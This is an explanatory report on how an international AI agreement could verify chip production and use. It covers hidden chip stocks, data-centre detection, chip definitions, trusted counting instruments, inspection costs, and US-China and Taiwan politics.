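*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification. These need little preparation, unlike most technical methods, but the paper rates the effectiveness of all three as unclear. The effectiveness of whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

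A secret fab is more likely to be reported than a hidden data centre because more people work there. If 500 people worked on a secret production line and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 39%. For a hidden data centre with 20 people, it would be 2%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is optimistic in a state that can frighten all of them at once.

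After a tip, inspectors need the right to inspect the suspected site, which is called a challenge inspection. This works well for a fab because nobody can dismantle a production line and remove the traces in a few days. Servers are much easier to move, and in Iraq even the heavy electromagnets were already on trucks when inspectors found them.

States may refuse such a visit or hesitate to request one. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea after seeing American satellite photographs. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a strong right to demand inspections on short notice, but no member used it for at least the first 25 years. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal as a violation in itself. That gives states a stronger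 reason to allow the visit, but if they still refuse, inspectors don't learn what is inside the building.

### Chips made before monitoring began

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how many existing chips might be hidden. They started with Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, and attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that further work could trace most of these 4.5 million chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

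They use that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is imprecise partly because the 20.2 million "chips" may really be units of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's worldwide total as 20 million H100-equivalents. Tracing a chip's owner is also easier than finding the chip. Epoch AI had located facilities with only 15% of the total, although it had looked only for large ones.

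Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies mainly on sales figures and company statements, so some of the owners it names may no longer have their chips. A server that a trader has diverted could still appear under the first buyer's name, and the estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips. Chip companies also record many sales when they deliver to an assembler, and Epoch AI's main figures omit chips that Nvidia and others have made but not sold.

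Even for China alone, estimates of AI computing power are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips abroad that they use remotely, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A verifier with only the ChinaTalk estimate would have no strong reason to reject a Chinese declaration of either 2 million or 4 million, counted the same way.

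Stocks of parts are no easier to estimate. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies had stored more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the American controls on HBM began, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026, but it bases that date on a model of Huawei's production, not a count of the stored stacks.

### Old stock compared with new leakage

A monitor with limited money has to decide whether to look harder for old chips or count new ones more accurately. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and Huawei together will make chips equal to nearly 24 million H100s in 2026. If the monitor missed 1% of that output, about 239,000 H100-equivalents a year would go uncounted. A hidden stock of a million H100-equivalents would equal about four years of missed production at that rate.

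Counting physical chips without adjusting for speed gives a very different answer. Nvidia and Huawei will make about 7.4 million chips in 2026, so 1% leakage is 74,000 chips a year, and the old stock of a million equals more than 13 years of it. The first comparison is better because newer chips are much faster, though it assumes that the hidden chips are as fast as an H100 on average.

Growth also reduces the relative importance of the old stock. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continued, a constant leak rate of 1% would let out about 600,000 H100-equivalents in the second year, and the total leaked since the start would pass a million early in the third. Without a production cap, even a small error at the factories would soon matter more than the missing old chips. Under a strict cap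 or a halt, the old stock would remain the larger problem for much longer.

### Looking for the data centres

Old chips have to be somewhere with power and cooling, so satellites might help find them. Koopmanschap and Barten give the example of a site with 10,000 H100s. The servers could fit into a building of 2,000 m², but they would give off about 10 megawatts of heat, which normally requires a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A small building with such a large cooling system would stand out, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

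A data centre with 1,000 H100s needs only air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In the one test that the two researchers cite, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with smaller data centres being harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

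Electricity records also get harder to interpret as sites get smaller. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is about what a 100-chip site draws. Cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of steady power, and the US government has identified 137 of them. Inspectors would need honest records from the electricity company, which they couldn't count on if the state hiding the chips controlled the company.

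All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They say the range is very uncertain and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. Even the low end is far above the largest undeclared cluster that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows.

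The most practical first step is probably to compare each country's declaration with the sellers' records. Manufacturers know the serial numbers of many chips they have sold, so inspectors could trace each of these from its first buyer to its current location. A temporary amnesty might persuade some owners to report chips they had acquired illegally. Inspectors still could not tell chips that owners hid from chips they threw away without a record.

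### Chips outside the definition

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips and leave consumer graphics cards to later research. Scher and Thiergart also expect an agreement to identify certain chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as American export controls do. Such a boundary is hard to avoid because inspectors can't track every phone and games console, but it leaves a lot of useful hardware outside the register.

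Three of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards can perform about as many 8-bit operations per second as one H100. They have less memory and much slower connections, so they are poor substitutes for H100s when training a large model across many chips. That disadvantage is shrinking as researchers learn to train models with less communication between machines. If the definition included gaming cards, 49 of them would exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but otherwise no number of them would count toward it.

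Companies also design chips to fall just outside a rule. The American controls of October 2022 covered a fast chip only if its connections to other chips were also fast. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 was as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic that matters for AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

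A year later the American government closed that gap with a limit on processing power, and Nvidia responded with the H20. It has only about 15% of the H100's 8-bit computing speed, but it can read its memory almost 20% faster. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text, so the H20 is more useful for that work than its processing power suggests. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes two other reduced-performance products for China, the RTX Pro 6000D and the B30A. The B30A is a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, and IFP expected it to be much faster than the H20.

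Political decisions can also change which chips are restricted. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, a chip more powerful than any it had allowed there before (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). An export-control agency can change its rules alone, but the parties to an agreement would have to negotiate each new definition. A party whose companies made the newly covered chips would have a reason to delay.

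Setting a low threshold would help, because monitors could register borderline chips at the factory and let the parties decide later which ones to restrict. Chips that leave the factory unregistered are hard to register later, since they become part of the untraced stock. The drawbacks are a longer register and more complaints from companies whose products turn out to be harmless. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes export controls on non-AI chips.

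### Counting chips and measuring computing power

A perfect count of AI chips would still be a poor measure of computing power, because the chips differ so much. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The group's estimates, including Epoch AI's sales table for older chips, give these averages:

| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents | Average per chip |
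|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100s sold in the third quarter of 2022 | 215,200 | 67,855 | 0.3 |
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 0.6 |
| Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 | about 800,000 | 2 million | 2.5 |
| Nvidia's expected output in 2026 | 5.9 million | 23 million | 3.9 |

If the United States and China each agreed to make no more than a million AI chips a year, China would have good reason to object, because at the 2026 averages a million Nvidia chips would have more than six times the computing power of a million Huawei chips. If the cap were set in H100-equivalents instead, China could make more than six times as many chips as the United States, and inspectors would have to track all of them.

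A limit on the number of chips would also encourage both sides to make each chip faster, which can happen quickly. Shipments of the Google chips in the table rose by about 65% in one quarter while their total computing power doubled, so a monitor who counted only units would have missed part of the increase.

Every new model therefore needs a conversion factor before it leaves the factory. Huawei expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of its original plan, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A committee that reviewed conversion factors once a year could easily set the factor for such a chip too late. Inspectors could instead run a standard test on a few samples of each new model, and the result would apply to all chips of that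 type in the register.

No single conversion factor between chips is right for every job. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, but it reads memory only twice as fast as the version of the Ascend 950 with HBM. A treaty negotiator could honestly defend either ratio. H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed, according to Epoch AI's analysis of Google's chips.

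The difference matters more as companies use a larger share of their chips to run models. Epoch AI has a separate index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An agreement to limit the number of AI agents at work would therefore need a different unit from an agreement to limit training.

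### What the chips are doing

Even an exact total in the right unit doesn't show what the chips are used for. The same servers could be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. The owner may not be the user, because many AI companies rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats how much computing power exists, who owns it and who uses it as separate questions. A register could correctly list a chip as being in a Malaysian data centre while a company in another country used it over the internet.

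To check how chips are used, inspectors need to know how much computing the known chips could do in total, and a factory count helps provide that figure. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records its chips' work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Inspectors could test the record by repeating part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

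The accounts would have to be very accurate. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million H100-hours in a 30-day month. The largest training run permitted under the draft by Scher and colleagues takes about 280,000 H100-hours, or 0.4% of that. If the accounts covered 99% of the chips' time, the remaining 1% would be enough for two such runs.

Limiting the connections between chips might reduce how much inspectors have to account for. In one version that Scher and Thiergart consider promising, the chips in each group of 128 communicate quickly with each other, but the group has only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger amount of data that training across several groups normally requires. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the owner's software. Better methods for training over slow links would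 weaken this limit.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check declared work: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. All three still need research, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until that research progresses. Their working paper has not yet gone through formal peer review. It covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so its methods might not detect much smaller violations.

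When inspectors can't confirm what chips are doing, Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch them off, with inspectors or approved instruments continuously checking that they stay off. Checking that chips are off is easier than verifying a training record, and the rule gives owners a reason to help develop better methods, since they can use their chips again once a reliable check exists. But inspectors can apply the rule only to chips they know about, so it doesn't cover an undeclared production line or an old stock in a hidden building.

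## Secrets, trusted instruments, cost and consent

A fab's owner may refuse to let monitors in even if it has nothing to hide about its output. The records and machines that show how many AI chips a fab has made also show how it makes them, which competitors spend billions of dollars trying to learn. Monitors would have to count the chips while seeing little else, using equipment that both sides trust.

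### What the owner would want to hide

Yield is probably the most sensitive number. A customer who knows it can estimate what each working chip costs the fab and bargain harder, and a competitor can see how far it trails the fab. The fab's owner would also guard its process recipes, the temperatures, gas mixtures and timings for hundreds of steps. Counting boxes of wafers would not reveal a recipe, but a camera over a machine might record one from the screen.

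Even a total with no breakdown by customer can reveal how much a customer ordered. If a fab reports 10,000 AI wafers in a month, a customer that ordered 6,000 can work out that its competitors ordered the other 4,000. Inspectors would therefore have to keep the totals confidential.

The host state has its own concerns about monitoring. A fab may make chips for radar or missiles on the same line as commercial ones, and the quantities could give inspectors some idea of how many weapons the state is building. A floor plan would help a saboteur. New equipment can also do damage by accident. In August 2018, a virus entered TSMC's network through a new machine that staff had not scanned, and it stopped production at several fabs. TSMC first estimated that this would cut its revenue for the quarter by about 3%.

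Engineers from equipment suppliers work inside fabs every day under confidentiality agreements, although these sometimes fail. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees with stealing details of its newest process, allegedly to help a supplier win orders. TSMC can sue a supplier or stop buying from it, but it would have much less power over a foreign government's inspector with diplomatic immunity.

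Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. The trade-off is worse when the information is more sensitive, when the inspector sees more than the check needs, and when the other side knows less already. By that standard, revealing die size does little harm compared with revealing yield, which strengthens the case for counting good and bad dies together.

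### Ways to limit access

Arms-control inspectors have worked under such limits for decades. When Americans and Russians inspected each other's missiles, the host covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state facing a challenge inspection to cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present.

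Commercial uranium enrichment plants are a closer match for fabs, because their centrifuge designs are trade secrets that would also help anyone who wants to build a bomb. In the early 1980s, the countries that owned such plants agreed with the IAEA on a limited number of short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls. Inspectors could check that nobody had rearranged the pipes to make weapons material, but they had no right to study how the centrifuges worked.

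A stricter option is an instrument that measures something secret and shows only a yes or a no. American and Russian scientists worked on such an instrument with the IAEA from 1996 to 2002. It would measure the plutonium in a closed container and turn on a green light if the plutonium met agreed conditions, or a red one if it didn't. In 2000 American scientists demonstrated a version to Russian specialists at Los Alamos, but no treaty has used one.

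| Method | Possible use in a chip factory | Use in arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Shrouding | Covers over screens and unrelated machines | Routine for warhead counts |
| Random selection | Inspectors choose which boxes to open | Routine, including canisters at Votkinsk |
| Instrument that reports a total | Counter that shows only wafers per day | IAEA counters for used reactor fuel |
| Instrument that reports yes or no | Camera that says only whether a wafer carries large dies | Demonstrated, but not used under a treaty |
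| Encrypted commitment to records | Fab fixes its logs without showing them | On paper only |

A camera that reported only whether a wafer held AI chips would protect a chip's design better than a photograph that inspectors could keep. But a person would have to judge every alarm. If the camera wrongly flagged one wafer in a thousand at a fab that ships 10,000 a month, inspectors would have to examine about ten non-AI wafers each month. They would get no alarm when the camera wrongly passed an AI wafer, so they would need to test the camera regularly with wafers whose contents both sides knew.

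### Records opened on challenge

An encrypted commitment lets a fab keep a record private while allowing a monitor to check later that it hasn't been changed. The fab runs the record through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and gives the monitor only the string. The monitor can later request the record and run the same calculation on it. If the fab has changed even one digit, the result will be a different string.

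The fab first has to add a long random number to each record so that the monitor can't feasibly guess its contents. Otherwise, if the fab starts at most 2,000 wafers a day, the monitor could calculate the string for every number from 0 to 2,000 and see which one matches.

One short string can also cover many records. The fab combines the records' strings in pairs, combines the resulting strings in pairs, and continues until only one remains. For 10,000 wafer records, the monitor receives a single 32-byte string. When the monitor asks to see one wafer's record, the fab reveals that record and 14 intermediate strings, which are enough to prove that the record was in the original set while keeping the other 9,999 secret.

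Inspectors could pick a few wafers from a box, ask for their records and check the wafers against them. The fab could also commit to its full recipe logs in this way and reveal them only in a serious dispute, or years later when the process was out of date. Harack and colleagues suggest using several hash functions in parallel in case someone finds a weakness in one. Like signed logs, commitments can't stop a fab from recording a false number. Inspectors would also have to treat a refusal to reveal a record as a failed inspection.

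### An instrument that neither side trusts

The host must confirm that a wafer counter isn't a listening device, a check called certification, and the inspector must confirm that the host hasn't made it undercount, a check called authentication. The two checks conflict because the side that handles the device last has the best chance to alter it.

The host's fear has a historical basis. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's camera network in Iraq as cover for equipment that intercepted Iraqi military communications, apparently without the UN inspectors' knowledge.

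Baker and colleagues list precautions for devices attached to AI chips in data centres, and most would suit a fab. Both sides would use the same design, as simple as possible and open for anyone to examine, and they might develop it together. The host would watch the devices being made, scan them, and take a random sample apart. The host would also physically limit how much data each device can send. The inspectors would want suppliers they trust and cases that show any attempt to open them.

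Counting wafers is easier to secure than most tasks because the answer is short. A daily total of up to 4,095 wafers fits in 12 bits, so a year of reports takes 4,380 bits, or about 550 bytes. If the device has no radio and can send only those 12 bits a day, it couldn't leak a process recipe in any useful time. A camera that transmitted pictures would be far harder to limit.

The electronics can be simple too, because a counter that handles a few wafers a minute doesn't need fast chips. It can use much older, slower chips with large features and a single layer, which examiners can reliably image. For advanced chips, Harack and colleagues say that nobody knows how to prove, without destroying the chip, that it contains only the agreed design, or how to prove that two such chips are identical.

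#### One unit to install and one to take apart

Suppose a fab needs 50 counters. The inspectors bring 100 identical ones, and the two sides draw lots to decide which 50 go on the line. The host takes the other 50 apart. If the inspectors had doctored five of the 100 to spy on the fab, there is about a 3% chance that the host would find none of them. If they had doctored only one, the host would miss it half the time. The host therefore also needs the limit on data, so that the inspectors would gain very little from a single doctored counter.

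Neither side should control the draw. Each can write down a number from 0 to 99 and seal it in an envelope. They open the envelopes together, add the numbers and use the last two digits to pick a unit, then repeat the process for the next one. As long as one side chooses its numbers at random, the other can't steer the result.

The inspectors also need to know that the host hasn't altered the units, so the crates should stay under both sides' seals until the draw. After installation, the host's staff are beside the devices every day and could tamper with them. Every few months, inspectors could choose a few counters at random, replace them with spares and take the old ones apart in front of the host's engineers. Before the inspectors open them, the host would erase any stored data that went beyond the agreed totals.

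Harack and colleagues suggest another arrangement for data-centre networks, in which each side and a third party install separate devices that record the same traffic. A fab could similarly have three wafer counters in a row. If the host's counter showed 900 wafers and the other two showed 1,000, everyone would know which to examine. This protects against a counter that gives false readings, but the host would have to check two extra devices for spying.

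### China's questions to Nvidia

A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it is to clear a complicated chip of suspicion. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator noted that American legislators wanted exported AI chips to report their location and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia already had the technology to track its chips and shut them down remotely.

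Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and its chief security officer argued that building them in would help hackers. China published no evidence of a backdoor. But Nvidia couldn't prove that none existed, because nobody can examine every circuit in a chip with tens of billions of transistors and still use the chip afterward. Over the next few weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

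Beijing may have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chipmakers or gaining leverage in trade talks. But its suspicion had some basis, since American officials had been hiding trackers in server shipments. They have similarly distrusted Huawei's network equipment for years.

China could refuse to buy the H20, but under an inspection agreement it would have to accept a rival's devices inside its most important factories, so it would presumably ask harder questions about them. A counter made from old, simple chips that Chinese engineers can take apart would be much easier to defend than an AI chip. This is also a reason to keep the count separate from security features built into AI chips.

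### Cost

The best-known estimates of the burden of inspections come from Baker, who compared inspections of AI chips with the IAEA's nuclear inspections. He looked at the number of inspections, the number of items examined and the production lost to interruptions, and adjusted the last two for the size of the world economy. On each measure, he expected the burden on AI to be either lower than the nuclear one or higher by less than a factor of ten.

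His estimate for items assumes a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, where a violation requires 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a violation. By his count, the IAEA checks around 165,000 seals and other items a year. With 20 million chips, which is closer to today's stock, the same formula gives only about 4,600 checks for a violation that needs 10,000 chips.

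Baker assumed that an average nuclear plant loses two days of production a year to interruptions, which costs 0.002% of world output. His deliberately pessimistic figure for AI chips was 0.006%, but it covers only inspections of chips in use. He assumed that monitors could measure a fab's production without stopping it and warned that costs could otherwise be much higher.

That warning matters more than the estimates. A fab that finishes 30,000 wafers a month and sells each for $17,000, roughly what analysts have reported for five-nanometre wafers, would lose $17 million in sales for each day of lost production.

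A real stoppage can cost much more than the lost hours of production, because restarting hundreds of machines takes time and unfinished wafers may spoil. When a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the plant took more than a month to return to normal. Samsung put the loss at 300 to 400 billion won (about $270 million to $360 million at the time).

Inspectors would cost little by comparison. If 20 fabs each had 30 resident inspectors, as at Votkinsk, and each inspector cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $180 million a year, or about 0.15% of the annual sales of 20 fabs like the one in the example. If monitoring stopped all 20 fabs for one day, they would lose $340 million in sales, almost twice the yearly cost of the inspectors.

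An inspectorate therefore couldn't copy the nuclear practice of closing a plant to measure its stock. The measurement can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks at a large site, according to an IAEA publication that Baker cites. A fab would need a running count, with inspectors inspecting boxes and records while production continued.

Cleanrooms limit what inspectors can do. People shed skin and fibres that ruin wafers, so everyone inside wears a full suit, and the wafers travel in boxes that stay closed except at the machines. An inspector who opened a box in the corridor could ruin every wafer in it. Cameras must not shed particles or disturb nearby machines. In the lithography area, they also can't use ordinary white lamps, because blue and ultraviolet light would expose the light-sensitive resist on the wafers. Most monitoring would have to take place through windows, at the points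 where machines already open the boxes, or at the exit.

### Readiness

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as "high", their top rating, which means that they know of no major technical obstacle. They expect these measures to take less than a year to design and introduce.

The rating depends on Scher and Thiergart's assumption that all the major powers would have political will like that of the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. They also allow up to two years for monitoring the gates of data centres, which seems odd given that installing equipment in a fab is at least as difficult.

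A year may be enough for simple measures such as resident inspectors, cameras over the exits and seals on boxes. Counters on scanners would probably take longer, because the fab and the scanner maker would have to test that the counters don't affect production, and the two governments would have to agree on the design. Similar steps delayed CargoScan at Votkinsk.

Harack and colleagues sound much more doubtful about fabs. They think mutual verification of how advanced chips are made "may not be politically feasible" because it could reveal the secrets of firms such as TSMC and Nvidia. Scher co-wrote both reports, though not every author of the Harack report agrees with all of it. Both judgements can be right, since one assumes the political will exists and the other is about whether it would.

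Harack and colleagues are mainly concerned with proving that a chip contains no hidden functions, which requires close knowledge of the design and the manufacturing process. Counting production requires much less of this knowledge. Ilhan and colleagues propose stronger checks for the most critical chips than for the rest, and a monitor could similarly reserve its most intrusive measures for AI wafers.

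### Who would have to agree

A fab's owner would need permission from its government and, in practice, from its largest customers before it could consent to monitoring. South Korean and Taiwanese laws restrict the transfer of key chip technology, and the owner has promised its customers secrecy by contract.

In September 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked companies around the world for data on their stocks, orders and main customers, to help it understand a chip shortage. The request was voluntary, but officials hinted that they might make it compulsory. TSMC and Samsung replied by the November deadline but withheld details about individual customers. They might also accept a count of their chips if it didn't name customers.

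South Korea's consent would cover most of the world's HBM production. Samsung and SK Hynix also own large memory plants in China, so monitors there would need both governments to cooperate. The Netherlands has no leading fab, but it licenses ASML's exports and could let the company share sales and service records. Data from a scanner in use belong to the fab, so Dutch permission wouldn't be enough to share them.

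The United States could pressure its allies to accept monitoring by making it a condition of supplying the American machines and software their fabs depend on. Their consent would probably last only as long as that dependence. The United States would also have to open fabs on its own soil to monitoring, including Intel's plants and TSMC's in Arizona.

No other government's consent can replace China's, because Chinese plants already work without the best foreign machines. China would ask for something in return. Most American AI chips are made in Taiwan, so inspectors who visited only fabs in the United States would miss most of the American supply. Russia complained that monitoring at Votkinsk had become one-sided, and China would have a much stronger complaint if inspectors could visit its fabs but not Taiwan's.

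### Taiwan

Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as a province, so Taiwan couldn't simply sign a treaty that China had also signed. Nuclear inspectors have worked around this problem for more than 50 years.

Taiwan's government joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 as the Republic of China. In December 1971, soon after the UN transferred China's seat to Beijing, the IAEA did the same, and Taiwan lost its membership. But the agency, Taiwan and the United States also concluded a safeguards agreement that month, and inspections continued. The IAEA calls Taiwan "Taiwan, China" in its reports and treats its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental. Taiwan later accepted the agency's stronger inspection measures.

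A chip agreement could copy this arrangement. The inspectorate would sign with the authorities in Taipei and with the United States, and its documents would not specify Taiwan's legal status. Another model is the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but has limits. The 1971 arrangement preserved obligations that Taiwan had already accepted, but a chip agreement would have to create new ones, and Beijing could block them. Nuclear inspections gave China more confidence that Taiwan wasn't building a bomb, while inspections of TSMC would give it information about the industry that supplies its main rival.

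Taiwan would have a different objection. Many people there see the chip industry as part of the island's protection, because other countries would suffer if a war stopped it. They would hesitate to reveal the layout and output of the fabs to an inspectorate that China helped to run. The IAEA lets states refuse individual inspectors. Taiwan could insist on the right to refuse Chinese nationals, but China would then have to trust a count made entirely by others.

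American support didn't make inspections sufficient either. Taiwan pursued nuclear weapons research while IAEA inspectors were visiting. The United States forced Taiwan to close its main research reactor in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to America.

### Talks between the United States and China

By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were discussing AI, but their announced aims stopped well short of inspections. In September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described candid and constructive exchanges during trade consultations. Later that month, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House expected a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November.

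According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same aims and adds his warning that neither side should have illusions about their differences. He planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in November.

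None of the aims Bessent listed involves counting chips or visiting factories. An incident channel can work even if each side hides how many chips it has. The channel could still help with monitoring later, because officials who already talk to each other could deal faster with a broken seal or a camera that stops working.

Meanwhile, American chip policy was moving towards tighter protection. Business Today reported on November 16 that Trump had ordered another crackdown on companies suspected of moving Nvidia's chips to China illegally. The United States also accused China of failing to honour the trade truce of late 2025. In the same week, members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, promised stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology. Having just made that promise, their governments will find it awkward to invite Chinese engineers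 to examine instruments in their fabs.

### Would rivals let inspectors in?

The best reason to think countries might accept factory inspections is that the Soviet Union did. It rejected on-site inspections for decades as legalized spying, but by 1988 American inspectors were living beside one of its missile factories. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By comparison, the location and output of a chip factory don't seem too secret to share.

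Baker also found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors before it covered all of a state's nuclear plants, and the INF Treaty came before START. If the pattern holds, governments could start with a modest count of chips at packaging plants and extend it to fabs later. Failures, as in Iraq, have also led to stronger verification. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect, though governments can't plan an agreement around one.

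The first objection is that the technology may be too valuable for states to accept limits on it. Harack and colleagues say that, on a pessimistic reading of history, no strategically important weapon without a substitute has ever been significantly limited. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, partly because inspectors might learn the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft that would have created an inspection system.

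A true count could also hurt the weaker side. Outside estimates of China's computing power vary by more than a factor of two, and China may benefit from that uncertainty. If China made an honest declaration and inspectors confirmed it, Washington would learn how well its export controls were working and which shortage to make worse. China would probably demand relief from those controls before revealing such figures, so the United States would have to give up an advantage in exchange for information.

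For now, the case against looks stronger. Both governments treat chips mainly as a way to win, whereas by 1987 American and Soviet leaders both wanted to get rid of the missiles in question. Baker expected in 2023 that states would be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority. He thought this might change as the risks became more pressing, and the new dialogue suggests that the change has begun.

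Technical work can begin before a political agreement. Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway practised inspecting the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead without using a real one. They jointly built an instrument that gives a yes-or-no answer, and in one exercise Norway played the nuclear power while British inspectors played the outsiders. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar exercise at an old fab or a packaging plant for ordinary chips, where neither country would have to show the other a process it still needed to protect. One team would count the output while the other tried to deceive it.
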